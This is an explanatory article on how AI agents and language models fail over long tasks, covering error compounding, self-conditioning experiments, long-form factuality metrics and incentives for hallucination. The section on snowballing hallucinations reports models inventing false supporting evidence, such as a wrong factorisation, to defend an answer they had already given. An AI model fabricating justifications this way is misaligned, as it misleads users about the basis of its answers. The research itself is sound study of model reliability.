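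The gap is smaller for some newer agents, but not all. GPT-4o lost about three fifths of its score over eight runs. GPT-6 Astra lost only about a fifth over twenty, though on the different tasks that Li and colleagues used. Kimi-K3, which is as recent as GPT-6 Astra, lost more than two thirds.

### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether more capable models fail in a consistent way or at random. They divided error into bias, which is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its answers scatter around that average. In their terms,

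error = bias² + variance

and a model's "error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance. For most experiments, they collected at least 30 answers per question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In the programming tasks, the error depended on which automatic tests the model's code passed.

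The random share rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in every setting. Long reasoning often goes with hard questions, so Hägele and colleagues also divided the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had a clearly higher random share, although accuracy was about the same in both. The difficulty of the question therefore can't be the whole explanation, but this doesn't prove that long reasoning causes random errors, because a model may reason for longer when its reasoning has already become confused.

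Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on all groups of general-knowledge questions, but the effect of size on the random share of those errors depended on difficulty. On easy questions, the random share fell with size. On the hardest, it stayed level or rose because bias fell faster than variance, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also found that bias fell faster than variance with size when they trained small models to imitate a step-by-step search for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models learned the goal faster than they learned to follow a long series of steps towards it.

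Allowing more reasoning slightly reduced the random share for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it much more, as expected with random errors.

On a pass/fail task, a larger random share of error means a more reliable model. If the success rate is p, the squared error is 1 − p, of which (1 − p)² is bias and p(1 − p) is variance. The random share is the variance divided by the total error, which equals p. A model that succeeds 99 times out of 100 has a random share of 99%, because its rare failures are exceptions to what it normally does.

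### Why the studies seem to disagree

Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models know more ways to solve a task. Hägele and colleagues find that the effect of model size on consistency depends on task difficulty. GPT-6 Astra is both highly capable and very consistent. Part of the disagreement comes from the metrics. The table applies three of them to agents A and B from the first section and to agent C, which has a 95% chance of success on every task.

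| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% | 95% |
| All five runs succeed (pass^5) | 60% | 7.8% | 77% |
| Consistency of outcomes | 1 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Random share of error | 0% | 60% | 95% |

Agent C has the highest pass^5, the second-highest consistency and the largest share of random errors. Someone choosing an agent for unsupervised work would probably want C, because its errors are rare, even though they are random. Agent A would be better only for tasks it has already shown it can do.

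The studies also define a repeated run differently. In their multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues gave the model a different random set of worked examples before each new answer, so their variance includes the effect of changing the prompt. Rabanser and colleagues kept the instructions fixed when measuring consistency, and they counted the effect of rewording under robustness.

Differences in difficulty explain another part. As a model improves, its success rate on a hard task may rise from zero to a half and later to nearly one, so it fails consistently at first, then gets mixed results, then succeeds consistently. A small model that fails almost everything can therefore be very consistent, like the least accurate agent in Princeton's table, which scores 0.80 for consistency. The same process would make larger models more consistent on easy tasks and less consistent on hard ones.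 It also fits the GAIA results, where consistency rose with difficulty for some models and fell for others, because harder tasks would make a weak model fail more consistently and a strong model succeed less consistently.

Neither explanation accounts for the difference in consistency between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, which had almost the same average score on the same tasks. Consistency must therefore depend on something besides average capability, such as training or the harness. The Qwen3 experiments held more of these factors constant because they compared models from one family, but they used short questions rather than long tasks with many actions.

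## Experiments that count errors step by step

Repeated runs show how often an agent fails a task, but not where in the task it goes wrong. To find out, researchers use simple tasks in which a program can check every step and the last step is meant to be as easy as the first. They can then see whether errors become more frequent as the task goes on. They can also alter what the model has already written and see how this affects later steps.

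### The running-total task

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues reported that models fail puzzles once the puzzles get long enough, and questioned whether the models really reason. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the models followed the correct plan for many steps before failing, and suspected that they were making mistakes in carrying it out. They therefore designed the running-total task, which requires no planning or recall from training.

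The model receives a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one or more of these words, looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total that starts at zero, and reports the new total. The task thus gives the model both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary). The prompt includes a small example with two words per turn, in which apple is worth 5, banana 0, cherry 7, grape −4, kiwi 2 and mango −1. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical model that makes one error.

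| Turn | Words | Change | Correct total | Model with one slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple, banana | 5 + 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | cherry, grape | 7 − 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | kiwi, mango | 2 − 1 | 9 | 10 |

Turn accuracy measures whether each answer follows correctly from the one before it. The third answer counts as correct because the model correctly added 1 to its own wrong total. Task accuracy counts only runs with no mistakes so far, so this run fails from the second turn onwards.

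### Larger models last longer

The main experiment used one word per turn and didn't let the models reason before answering. It covered Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, with 100 runs for each. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Its average per-step reliability over those turns was therefore about 95.5% at most. A model that was 99% reliable at every step would not have made a mistake in more than half of its runs until turn 69.

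Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, and the gains showed no sign of shrinking as models grew. Sinha and colleagues don't propose a formula, because neither model family has more than four sizes. The result is still good evidence that scale improves reliability separately from knowledge, because the smaller models already had all the knowledge the task required.

However, the first turn is an easier baseline than the later turns. With one word and a starting total of zero, the first answer is just the number in the dictionary, while every later turn also needs an addition. When Sinha and colleagues tested the operations separately, models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers, even over long sequences. Their accuracy declined slowly when they kept a running total of numbers given to them directly, and it was lower still when they also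 had to look the numbers up. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in combining the operations and carrying the total forward, which a benchmark of isolated steps would not measure.

### Errors planted in the history

Turn accuracy also fell in later turns. One possible cause is the length of the history alone, since models often do worse on longer inputs. Another is self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make new ones more likely. The two are hard to separate in an ordinary run because a longer history usually contains more mistakes.

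Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors by replacing the model's previous answers with artificial ones in the same format. They chose what share of these answers was wrong and measured accuracy at turn 100. If none of the answers are wrong, any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 comes from length. If two histories are equally long but one contains more errors, the difference in accuracy comes from the errors.

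Both effects appeared. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even after a perfect history, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Increasing model size helped only with the first effect. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but planted errors still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, so they may continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes, and larger models are better at picking up such patterns.

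Explicit reasoning removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models trained to reason this way. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards finishing the task rather than continuing the text. Another is that the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. In the reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

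Gemma3 models asked to think step by step still got worse after planted errors, but in that test the history also contained the flawed reasoning. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether training or the deletion of earlier reasoning protected Qwen3. This matters for agents because some harnesses may keep old reasoning in the context.

Only the runs with an error-free history measure per-step reliability. In those runs, the hazard rate rose for the smaller models and stayed nearly constant for at least 100 turns for the largest ones. Self-conditioning starts only after the first error, so it does the most harm in tasks where a single mistake would not otherwise have caused failure.

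### How far models got in a single turn

Sinha and colleagues also searched for the longest list of words that each model could add up in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning first, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 couldn't get past six words. With reasoning, the leading models of 2025 handled much longer lists. The last column of the table gives the number of steps per error that would produce 80% success at that length if the error rate were constant and the model corrected none of its errors.

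| Model | Steps in one turn | Steps per error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | about 9,750 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | about 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | about 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | about 540 |

GPT-5 got 18 times as far as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although by this calculation their per-step reliabilities were 99.99% and 99.8%.

A model could in principle add a list in parallel instead of in order. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of two-by-two matrices, which are harder to multiply in parallel. Without reasoning, no model could multiply even two matrices, and reasoning again improved results substantially.

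### Sudden drops in repetitive work

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that success fell more abruptly with length than in the p^n model, where it declines gradually. The study tested GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and two Gemini 2.5 models on tasks that repeat one operation N times, without tools. The models had to replace each letter in a string with the next one in a short alphabet, add two N-digit numbers, or multiply strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. An answer counted only if all of it was correct.

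Success was close to 100% on short problems but fell sharply on longer ones. A constant error rate fitted the results poorly for all 19 combinations of model and task. The problem length at which models got half the answers right ranged from 7 to 344. Each prompt contained ten problems, so a reply was about ten times as long.

To describe the collapse, Hou and colleagues use

success = exp(−β₀ N α^(N−1))

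where β₀ is the error rate for a single operation and α is the factor by which the rate grows with each added operation. If α is 1, the rate is constant. The fitted values were between 1.003 and 1.10. Even a small excess over 1 matters on long problems. If α is 1.01 and the model gets half of its 100-step problems right, it gets 81% right at 50 steps and 2% at 200. A constant error rate would give 71% and 25%. Three other formulas for a sudden drop fit about as well, so the data establish the drop but not its exact shape.

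A mix of easy and hard problems can't explain these curves, because it would make success fall more slowly, not faster. But the curves don't prove that errors become more frequent during a problem. In the formula, the error rate depends on the length of the whole problem, so a long string could cause more mistakes from the first letter onwards. Hou and colleagues interpret the drop as earlier steps affecting later ones, and compare it to interacting magnets. They leave the mechanism open, and scoring only complete answers can't identify it.

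On the quantum symbols, splitting each problem raised the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro got half the answers right from about 80 to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. Splitting would have made no difference if each operation had a fixed error rate. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of the benefit when it joined the pieces, because even when both halves were correct, it combined them into a wrong answer 18% of the time.

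Copying accuracy can collapse in the same way. *SepSeq* (2026) reports that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters correctly copied every list of up to 256 numbers but only 14% of lists with 257 to 512. If the error rate per number were constant, a model that copied 14% of 384-number lists correctly would copy only about 36% of 200-number lists correctly, rather than all of them. The version of the model trained to reason did worse on medium-length lists, so reasoning doesn't help with every kind of long task.

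Models sometimes perform an operation correctly but on the wrong item. In *Staying on Task* (2026), models worked through long lists of similar items, and the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 55% as the input grew from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The outputs were often internally consistent but answered the wrong item. For example, a model asked to sort random identifiers might produce a correctly sorted version of the wrong list. At the longest length, the best model scored 96% on arithmetic but 26% on rearranging tables.

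### Whether later steps are harder

A rising error rate could mean that the model gets worse as it works or that the later steps are harder. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows how easily these explanations can be confused. Qwen3-8B, answering without reasoning, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to write a running count, copy a code, add two numbers, and flag the record as a duplicate if the code had appeared before. Serval scored the four tasks separately over 20 runs, then repeated the experiment on a second machine.

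The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps on either machine. The error rate for processing a record stayed at about 0.4% per step, though it may have risen modestly. Only duplicate detection clearly got worse, with its error rate rising from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

But the model didn't get worse at detecting duplicates of equal difficulty. When the original record was 5 or 40 steps back, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. The additional errors came from duplicates whose originals were 150 or 300 steps back, which occurred only late in the run, and from new codes that the model mistook for duplicates. These false alarms rose from 1 to 39 as the number of codes to remember grew.

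Serval then changed one count in the history to a number ten too high. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. This differs from self-conditioning because the model made no new mistakes. It kept adding 1 correctly, so its turn accuracy would be 100%. All 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps when a reminder of the true count appeared before every later record.

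Irrelevant text hurt performance more than length did. When Serval inserted a block of unrelated prose and made-up codes before every record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs on each machine, but the error rate for processing records hardly changed. Harnesses often add notes and search results to what an agent reads, so a harness meant to help with one part of a job could disrupt another.

Larger models were better at detecting duplicates. Late in the run, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's error rate was 1/28 that of the 8-billion one. But the larger model lost count in two of its 20 runs, while the smaller one never did. These results come from one artificial task and one family of models without reasoning, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures.

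*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports a larger decline. Nine models, mostly from 2024, tracked account balances, followed changing variables, edited strings and used a tool to trace a hidden chain of links. On long tasks, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third. Mittal concludes that the hazard rate rises over the course of a run.

This conclusion doesn't follow if an early mistake makes later answers wrong. Suppose a model is 97% reliable at every step of a 30-step task, but once one balance is wrong, all later ones are too. On average, 85% of its first ten answers will be correct, but only 46% of its last ten. Mittal finds that models rarely recover after an error, so carried-over errors could account for much of the fall.

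The hidden-chain results are better evidence of a sharp decline because they count only complete successes. DeepSeek-V3 always reached targets two or four links away, but its success rate fell to 67% at eight links and 27% at sixteen. If its error rate per link were constant, a 27% success rate at sixteen links would imply 72% at four, rather than the observed 100%. Still, the longer chains are separate tasks, and these models are old by the standards of late 2026.

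Mittal also argues that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the text. When the software shortened the history, success fell faster as tasks got longer. But a shortened history may leave out something the model needs. Sinha and colleagues found that showing a model only recent turns helped in the running-total task, where the latest total is all it needs.

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave fifteen models written arithmetic procedures and let them reason. Each line combined earlier results, for instance by adding the first two numbers and then subtracting one of them from the sum. Average accuracy fell from 63% on five-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. Some failures had little to do with arithmetic, such as stopping early, skipping steps or giving no answer. Accuracy also fell by 24 percentage points when a step could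 use results from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent ones.

The decline is large but much slower than a constant error rate would produce. With a constant error rate per step, a model that completed 63% of five-step procedures would complete almost no 95-step ones. This decline is an average, and the models differed widely. Two did badly at every length, while others, including the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5, lost more than 55 points. Some procedures involve repeated multiplication, so their later steps can contain much larger numbers.

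### Real work and newer models

A toy task can show that a model makes mistakes even when it already has the right plan, but not how much of an agent's failure on real work comes from such mistakes, because real tasks also require planning, and mistakes in them can often be undone. *LongCoT*, a benchmark of 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic, is closer to real work. Each problem has many connected steps that leading models can do individually, but the model has to plan how to work through them. At the benchmark's release, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%, though both models are now well behind the best. Those low scores reflect failures of both planning and execution.

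Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading annotated failures. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in simulated household tasks resembled self-conditioning, often because the agent repeated a mistake. But an agent that misunderstood the task from the start would also repeat its mistakes, and only planting errors could show which was the cause.

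In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) examined tasks in which agents type commands into a computer terminal. They told the agent how many turns it had and looked for the smallest limit at which it could still succeed. Of the automatically generated tasks that a model could solve, 94% needed at most three turns, though models typically took five to seven without a stated limit. Many tasks that seem long therefore contain only a few decisions that depend on earlier results.

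Huang and colleagues then built 105 tasks that do require a long sequence of decisions. Solved tasks took a median of 40 turns. Most tasks have six segments, and a run ends at the first segment the agent fails. If each segment counts as one step, per-step reliability is the share of runs reaching a segment that pass it. It averaged 88% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 74% for GLM-5.3-Flash, the weakest of the six models. Sonnet 5.5 completed all six segments in 47% of runs and GLM-5.3-Flash in 16%.

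These figures agree with the p^n formula (0.88 to the power of 6 is 46%), but only because Huang and colleagues use the geometric mean, which guarantees the match. The figures show that small differences in reliability still compound in recent models, but not that reliability stays constant from segment to segment. Sonnet 5.5's successful runs took 38 turns on average, so its 47% success rate corresponds to an error rate of about 2% per turn, roughly 200 times the rate implied by GPT-5's performance on simple additions. Accuracy over long runs of trivial steps is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent will go wrong on realistic ones.

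Success on realistic tasks can also decline more slowly than in the toy experiments. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), as the workload grew about sixteenfold, the share of goals Grok 4.6 achieved within a task fell from 96% to 73%, and the share of whole tasks it completed fell from 90% to 52%. A constant risk of failure per unit of work would have cut task completion to 19%. One likely reason for the slower decline is that realistic tasks vary in difficulty. Repetitive laboratory problems are much more alike, so when the risk of failure rises with length, success drops suddenly.

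The newest models still fail many long tasks. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), the best of 15 models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 37 of 77 terminal tasks. Such scores can't show whether a model's failures began with a slip or a bad plan.

The two effects that Sinha and colleagues found probably matter less in these models than in the small ones of 2025. Length alone hardly affected the largest models over 100 simple turns, and self-conditioning disappeared in the Qwen3 models trained to reason, which most current agents also do. But that evidence comes from addition tasks, where the models ignored their earlier totals, and an agent on a real project can't ignore its earlier work. The tasks that Huang and colleagues used would suit a test with planted errors, though they didn't run one. An agent could start the fourth segment from the same correct files each time, with a history that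 contains either no mistakes or many.

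## Errors in long written answers

A model writing a biography from memory may state fifty facts in a row, and a checker can mark each one true or false. If each claim counts as a step, a long answer is another test of whether errors build up, in ordinary writing rather than repeated additions. Claim accuracy isn't quite the same as per-step reliability, because it averages over all claims, including those that follow a false one.

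### Scoring one claim at a time

Most current methods are based on *FActScore* (2023). A language model splits an answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each against a source such as Wikipedia. "Harrison Ford is an American actor, born on July 13, 1942" might become separate facts about his nationality, profession and date of birth. The score is the share of facts that the source supports, averaged over the questions that the tested model answered.

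*OpenFActScore* (2025) notes that this score assumes that the source settles every fact beyond dispute, that the source does not contradict itself, and that every fact has equal weight. A wrong middle name in a biography therefore lowers the score as much as an invented criminal conviction.

FActScore measures only precision, the share of claims that are right, so a model can raise its score by writing less. LongFact, a set of questions from 2024, came with a score called F1@K that also rewards completeness. K is the number of correct claims that a reader would want. If S of an answer's N claims are right, precision is S/N, recall is S/K (or 1 if S is larger than K), and

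F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with 49 correct claims out of 50 has an F1@64 of 0.86. An answer with 90 correct claims out of 100 scores 0.95, although it contains ten false claims instead of one. In the LongFact results quoted in *HalluLens* (2025), Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo.

Grading by a list of desired points favours long answers even more, because they have more chances to meet the grader's criteria. To offset this advantage, a test for clinicians in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000.

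The checkers also make mistakes. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, James Xu Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared three automatic methods with the majority verdict of three human judges on 786 claims. FActScore matched the verdict on 70% of claims. It checks claims against a single Wikipedia page, and it rejected a true statement about who directed a film because the page was about one of the actors. SAFE, the checker released with LongFact, uses Google searches and matched on 84%. The researchers' own method, BAFE, tries Wikipedia first and searches the web only for claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. It matched on 89%.

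Newer benchmarks test separately for different causes of wrong answers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) averages accuracy on four kinds of task: answering questions about images, answering from memory, answering with a search tool, and writing long answers based on a supplied document. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long, according to *Thomson* (2026). Three language models judge whether the whole answer is faithful to the document.

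### One error in fifty claims

At 98% accuracy per claim, an answer with 50 claims contains one false claim on average. If errors are independent, it has a 36% chance of containing none. An answer with 100 claims contains two false claims on average and has a 13% chance of containing none, even though its accuracy per claim is still 98%.

The p^n model from agent tasks gives only the 36% chance that every claim is true. That is the right figure if a single false claim spoils the answer, as an invented precedent can spoil a legal brief. For someone reading up on an unfamiliar subject, 49 true claims and one false one may be a good result, and the average number of errors is more informative. The average is also easier to estimate, because it doesn't depend on whether the errors cluster in a few answers.

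OpenAI publishes both kinds of figure for ChatGPT. The first three columns of numbers below come from its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers GPT-5 and earlier models. The last column is the share of answers that would contain a false claim if errors were independent and all of a model's answers were equally long.

| Model | False claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Answers with any error, if independent |
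|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 66% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 70% |
| GPT-5, without extended reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 48% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 29% |

Far fewer answers contained a major error than the last column suggests. Many false claims are probably minor, and false claims may also cluster in a few answers. The published figures don't show how much each explanation contributes.

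Error rates have fallen since. In OpenAI's next measurements, as reported by the website Aigazine, GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of claims wrong and made a major error in 5.8% of answers. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, since GPT-5 Thinking's rate of false claims is 4.5% in the earlier set and 1.1% in the new one. At a rate of 0.8%, a 50-claim answer would have a 67% chance of having no errors.

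Accuracy per claim has recently improved faster than accuracy per answer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that, on conversations in which users had reported factual errors, GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its answers were only 18% less likely to contain any error. Part of the difference could arise because an answer with several errors remains faulty until all of them are removed. If 80% of the old answers contained an error, many would have contained several, and removing a third of the errors would reduce the number of faulty answers by only about 18%.

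GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but only 3% fewer of its answers contained an error, which OpenAI attributes to its making more claims per answer. The 23% probably means that many fewer false claims per hundred, in which case answers with roughly a quarter more claims would account for the gap. The additional claims would then have offset most of the gain in reliability per claim. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra makes "substantially fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same kind of conversation, and warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in everyday use.

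### Three explanations for the effect of length

Zhao and colleagues found that the share of claims that are wrong rises with the length of the answer. If every claim had the same chance of being wrong, longer answers would contain more errors but the same share of errors. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, and changed only the requested length. The accuracy of the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. That of the other descriptions fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

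These averages suggest that accuracy falls soon after the opening and then hardly changes. If claims are spread evenly over the words, and a longer biography repeats the contents of the shorter one, the second hundred words are about 90% accurate and the next three hundred about 89%. A separate measurement by sentence fits this pattern, with 97% of claims correct in the first sentence, 92% in the second, and 91% across all sentences after the first.

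The researchers used the biographies to test three explanations. One was that errors lead to more errors, as in self-conditioning. They coded each unsupported claim as 1 and each supported claim as 0, then measured how strongly each value correlated with the values up to eight places later in the same biography. The correlation was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero at longer distances.

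With 9% of claims wrong, a correlation of 0.1 between errors in neighbouring claims means that a claim directly after an error is wrong about 18% of the time, compared with 8% after a correct claim. Zhao and colleagues call this effect weak and brief. It is brief, but "weak" may understate it. The first error doesn't necessarily cause the second, because neighbouring claims often come from the same sentence and one misunderstanding can make both false.

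To test causation, the researchers changed the first sentence of each biography. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth to July 14, 1943. GPT-4o then continued from either the original or the changed sentence.

| Accuracy of claims | First sentence | Second sentence | Everything after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opening | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Altered opening | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

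The planted errors had almost no effect on the text that followed. This is good evidence that an error in the opening doesn't spoil the rest of a biography, but the intervention was mild. Most claims in the altered sentences were still true, and little else in an actor's life depends on the exact date of birth. In the running-total experiments, by contrast, up to 100% of the answers in the history were wrong. Nobody has shown how GPT-4o would continue a biography in which every earlier sentence was false.

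Another possible cause was the length of the text. In a test of this, GPT-4o wrote 100 to 500 words on the person's early life or personal life, then 200 words on their career. Only the career section was scored. Its accuracy went from 92.5% to 92.3% as the early-life section grew, and from 92.5% to 92.8% as the personal-life section grew. A few hundred words of preceding text therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy. An agent's history can be hundreds of times longer, so this result doesn't show whether length matters for agents.

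The remaining explanation was that the model runs out of facts it knows well. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote two separate 400-word answers, each on a single topic, such as early life or career. In the other, each 400-word answer spent 200 words on each of the two topics. The total length and the balance of topics were the same, but the single-topic answers had to go into more detail. They were less accurate for every pair of topics, by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. For early life and personal life, accuracy was 82.5% in single-topic answers and 85.4% in two-topic answers.

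Zhao and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the model running out of reliable facts. Their experiments support only this one of the three explanations, though they infer it from the answers and can't observe what the model knows. They also tested only GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Their checker, BAFE, may exaggerate the effect because it counts a claim as false if it finds no support for it. Longer answers contain more obscure details, which are harder to confirm even when they are true.

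Later steps in a long answer seem to be harder, as with duplicate detection in the ledger experiment. An error rate that rises through a text is therefore weak evidence that a model gets worse as it writes.

### False claims that need defending

In an earlier study, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) did find errors that led to more errors. They gave GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The models had to decide whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. Answering these questions takes several steps, but the models almost always began with "yes" or "no" and explained afterwards.

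GPT-4 was right only 17% of the time and ChatGPT 40%. When they were wrong, they invented evidence for the answer they had given. GPT-4 said that 9,677 was not prime because it was 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When asked in a new conversation whether 13 divides 9,677, it answered correctly. Zhang and colleagues checked the models' other false claims in the same way, and GPT-4 rejected 87% of its claims and ChatGPT 67%. Those percentages may somewhat overstate how well the models recognise their errors, because "no" was always the right reply and a model inclined to say "no" would have scored well anyway.

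Zhang and colleagues expected one mistake to trigger others in open-ended writing too. The biographies suggest that this depends on whether later claims have to agree with the mistaken one. A model that has called a prime number composite needs a false factor to justify that answer, but it can get a birthday wrong and still describe the rest of a career correctly.

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering eliminated errors on the senator questions and cut error rates to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. About 95% of the remaining wrong answers contained a false claim that the model could recognize as false when asked about it separately. Reasoning first, which many current models do by default, prevents most hasty answers, but a mistake within the reasoning can have the same effect as a hasty answer.

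### Size, rare facts and declining to answer

Larger models contain more knowledge. *HalluLens* reports that they generally did better on LongFact. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, suggested that Grok 4's lead in accuracy on AA-Omniscience, the company's benchmark of difficult factual questions, might come from the model's number of parameters and training compute. But more knowledge doesn't always mean fewer false statements. In tests OpenAI published in 2025, o3 gave false answers 33% of the time, compared with 16% for the older o1. According to the news site Techzine, OpenAI attributed this partly to o3 making more claims overall, both correct and false.

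Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why scale alone may not remove such errors. Their proof starts from a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do this task, after a fashion, by accepting statements to which it assigns a probability above some threshold. A model that can't separate true statements from false ones in this way will also produce false ones. In symbols,

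err ≥ 2 × err_valid − V/E − δ

where err is the rate of errors in the model's own text and err_valid is its error rate at judging statements, half of which are valid. V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from being calibrated, that is, from matching how often statements are true. V/E is small for something like a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for each right one.

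For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the bound depends on the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If that share is 20%, a model fresh from its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share estimates how many birthdays don't appear in the data at all, and adding parameters can't supply those missing facts. The theory also fits the results on length, because a biography that starts with well-known facts eventually gets to ones that the training data rarely or never mention.

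The bound weakens as the term δ grows. Initial training pushes δ towards zero, but later training can raise it, for example by teaching the model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues therefore stress that errors are not inevitable. They blame tests for models' continued guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for declining, so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

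One proposal is to state a confidence target t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is nine points at a target of 90%. A model that is right with probability p then scores an average of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points by answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t.

Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 Thinking mini declined 52% of the time and o4-mini 1%. AA-Omniscience deducts one point for each wrong answer and none for declining, which corresponds to a target of 50%. The best scores were barely above zero when it launched in November 2025, and by the spring of 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which dropped the easiest questions, Gemini 4 Carbon leads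 with 54. The table's results are calculated from each model's published scores, which for GPT-5.5 date from the spring and use the older set of questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 93% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but gives nearly five times as many wrong answers. Its net score is only eight points lower, at 46 compared with 54. If nine points were deducted for each wrong answer, the same results would give Claude Fable 5.1 about −130 and Gemini 4 Carbon about +18, though both might answer more cautiously if told the penalty.

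Declining to answer can also make a weak model look reliable. Artificial Analysis defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right. An earlier version of its results page listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters. A model can achieve that rate by declining almost every question. Error rates therefore reflect both a model's knowledge, which grows with size much as other abilities do, and how often it declines, which depends more on training.

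### From claims to actions

An agent's steps usually depend on one another more than the sentences of a biography do. If an agent writes a 50-claim report that is 98% accurate and later acts on five of the claims, it has a 90% chance of acting only on true ones. If it builds a program in 50 stages, each built on the last and 98% likely to be correct, its chance of success is closer to 36% unless it finds and repairs its errors.

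An agent can't skip a step that the task requires, the way an author can leave out an uncertain fact. A job with fixed steps therefore has no direct counterpart to running out of well-known facts. Open-ended work may have one, such as when an agent lists every risk in a contract, because the agent decides how far to go and the last items are the least certain.

The method of the planted-error experiment applies to agents more than its result does. GPT-4o ignored a wrong birthday because nothing later relied on it. An agent that has misdiagnosed a software fault is closer to the model that had to justify its answer about 9,677, since each later step depends on the diagnosis.

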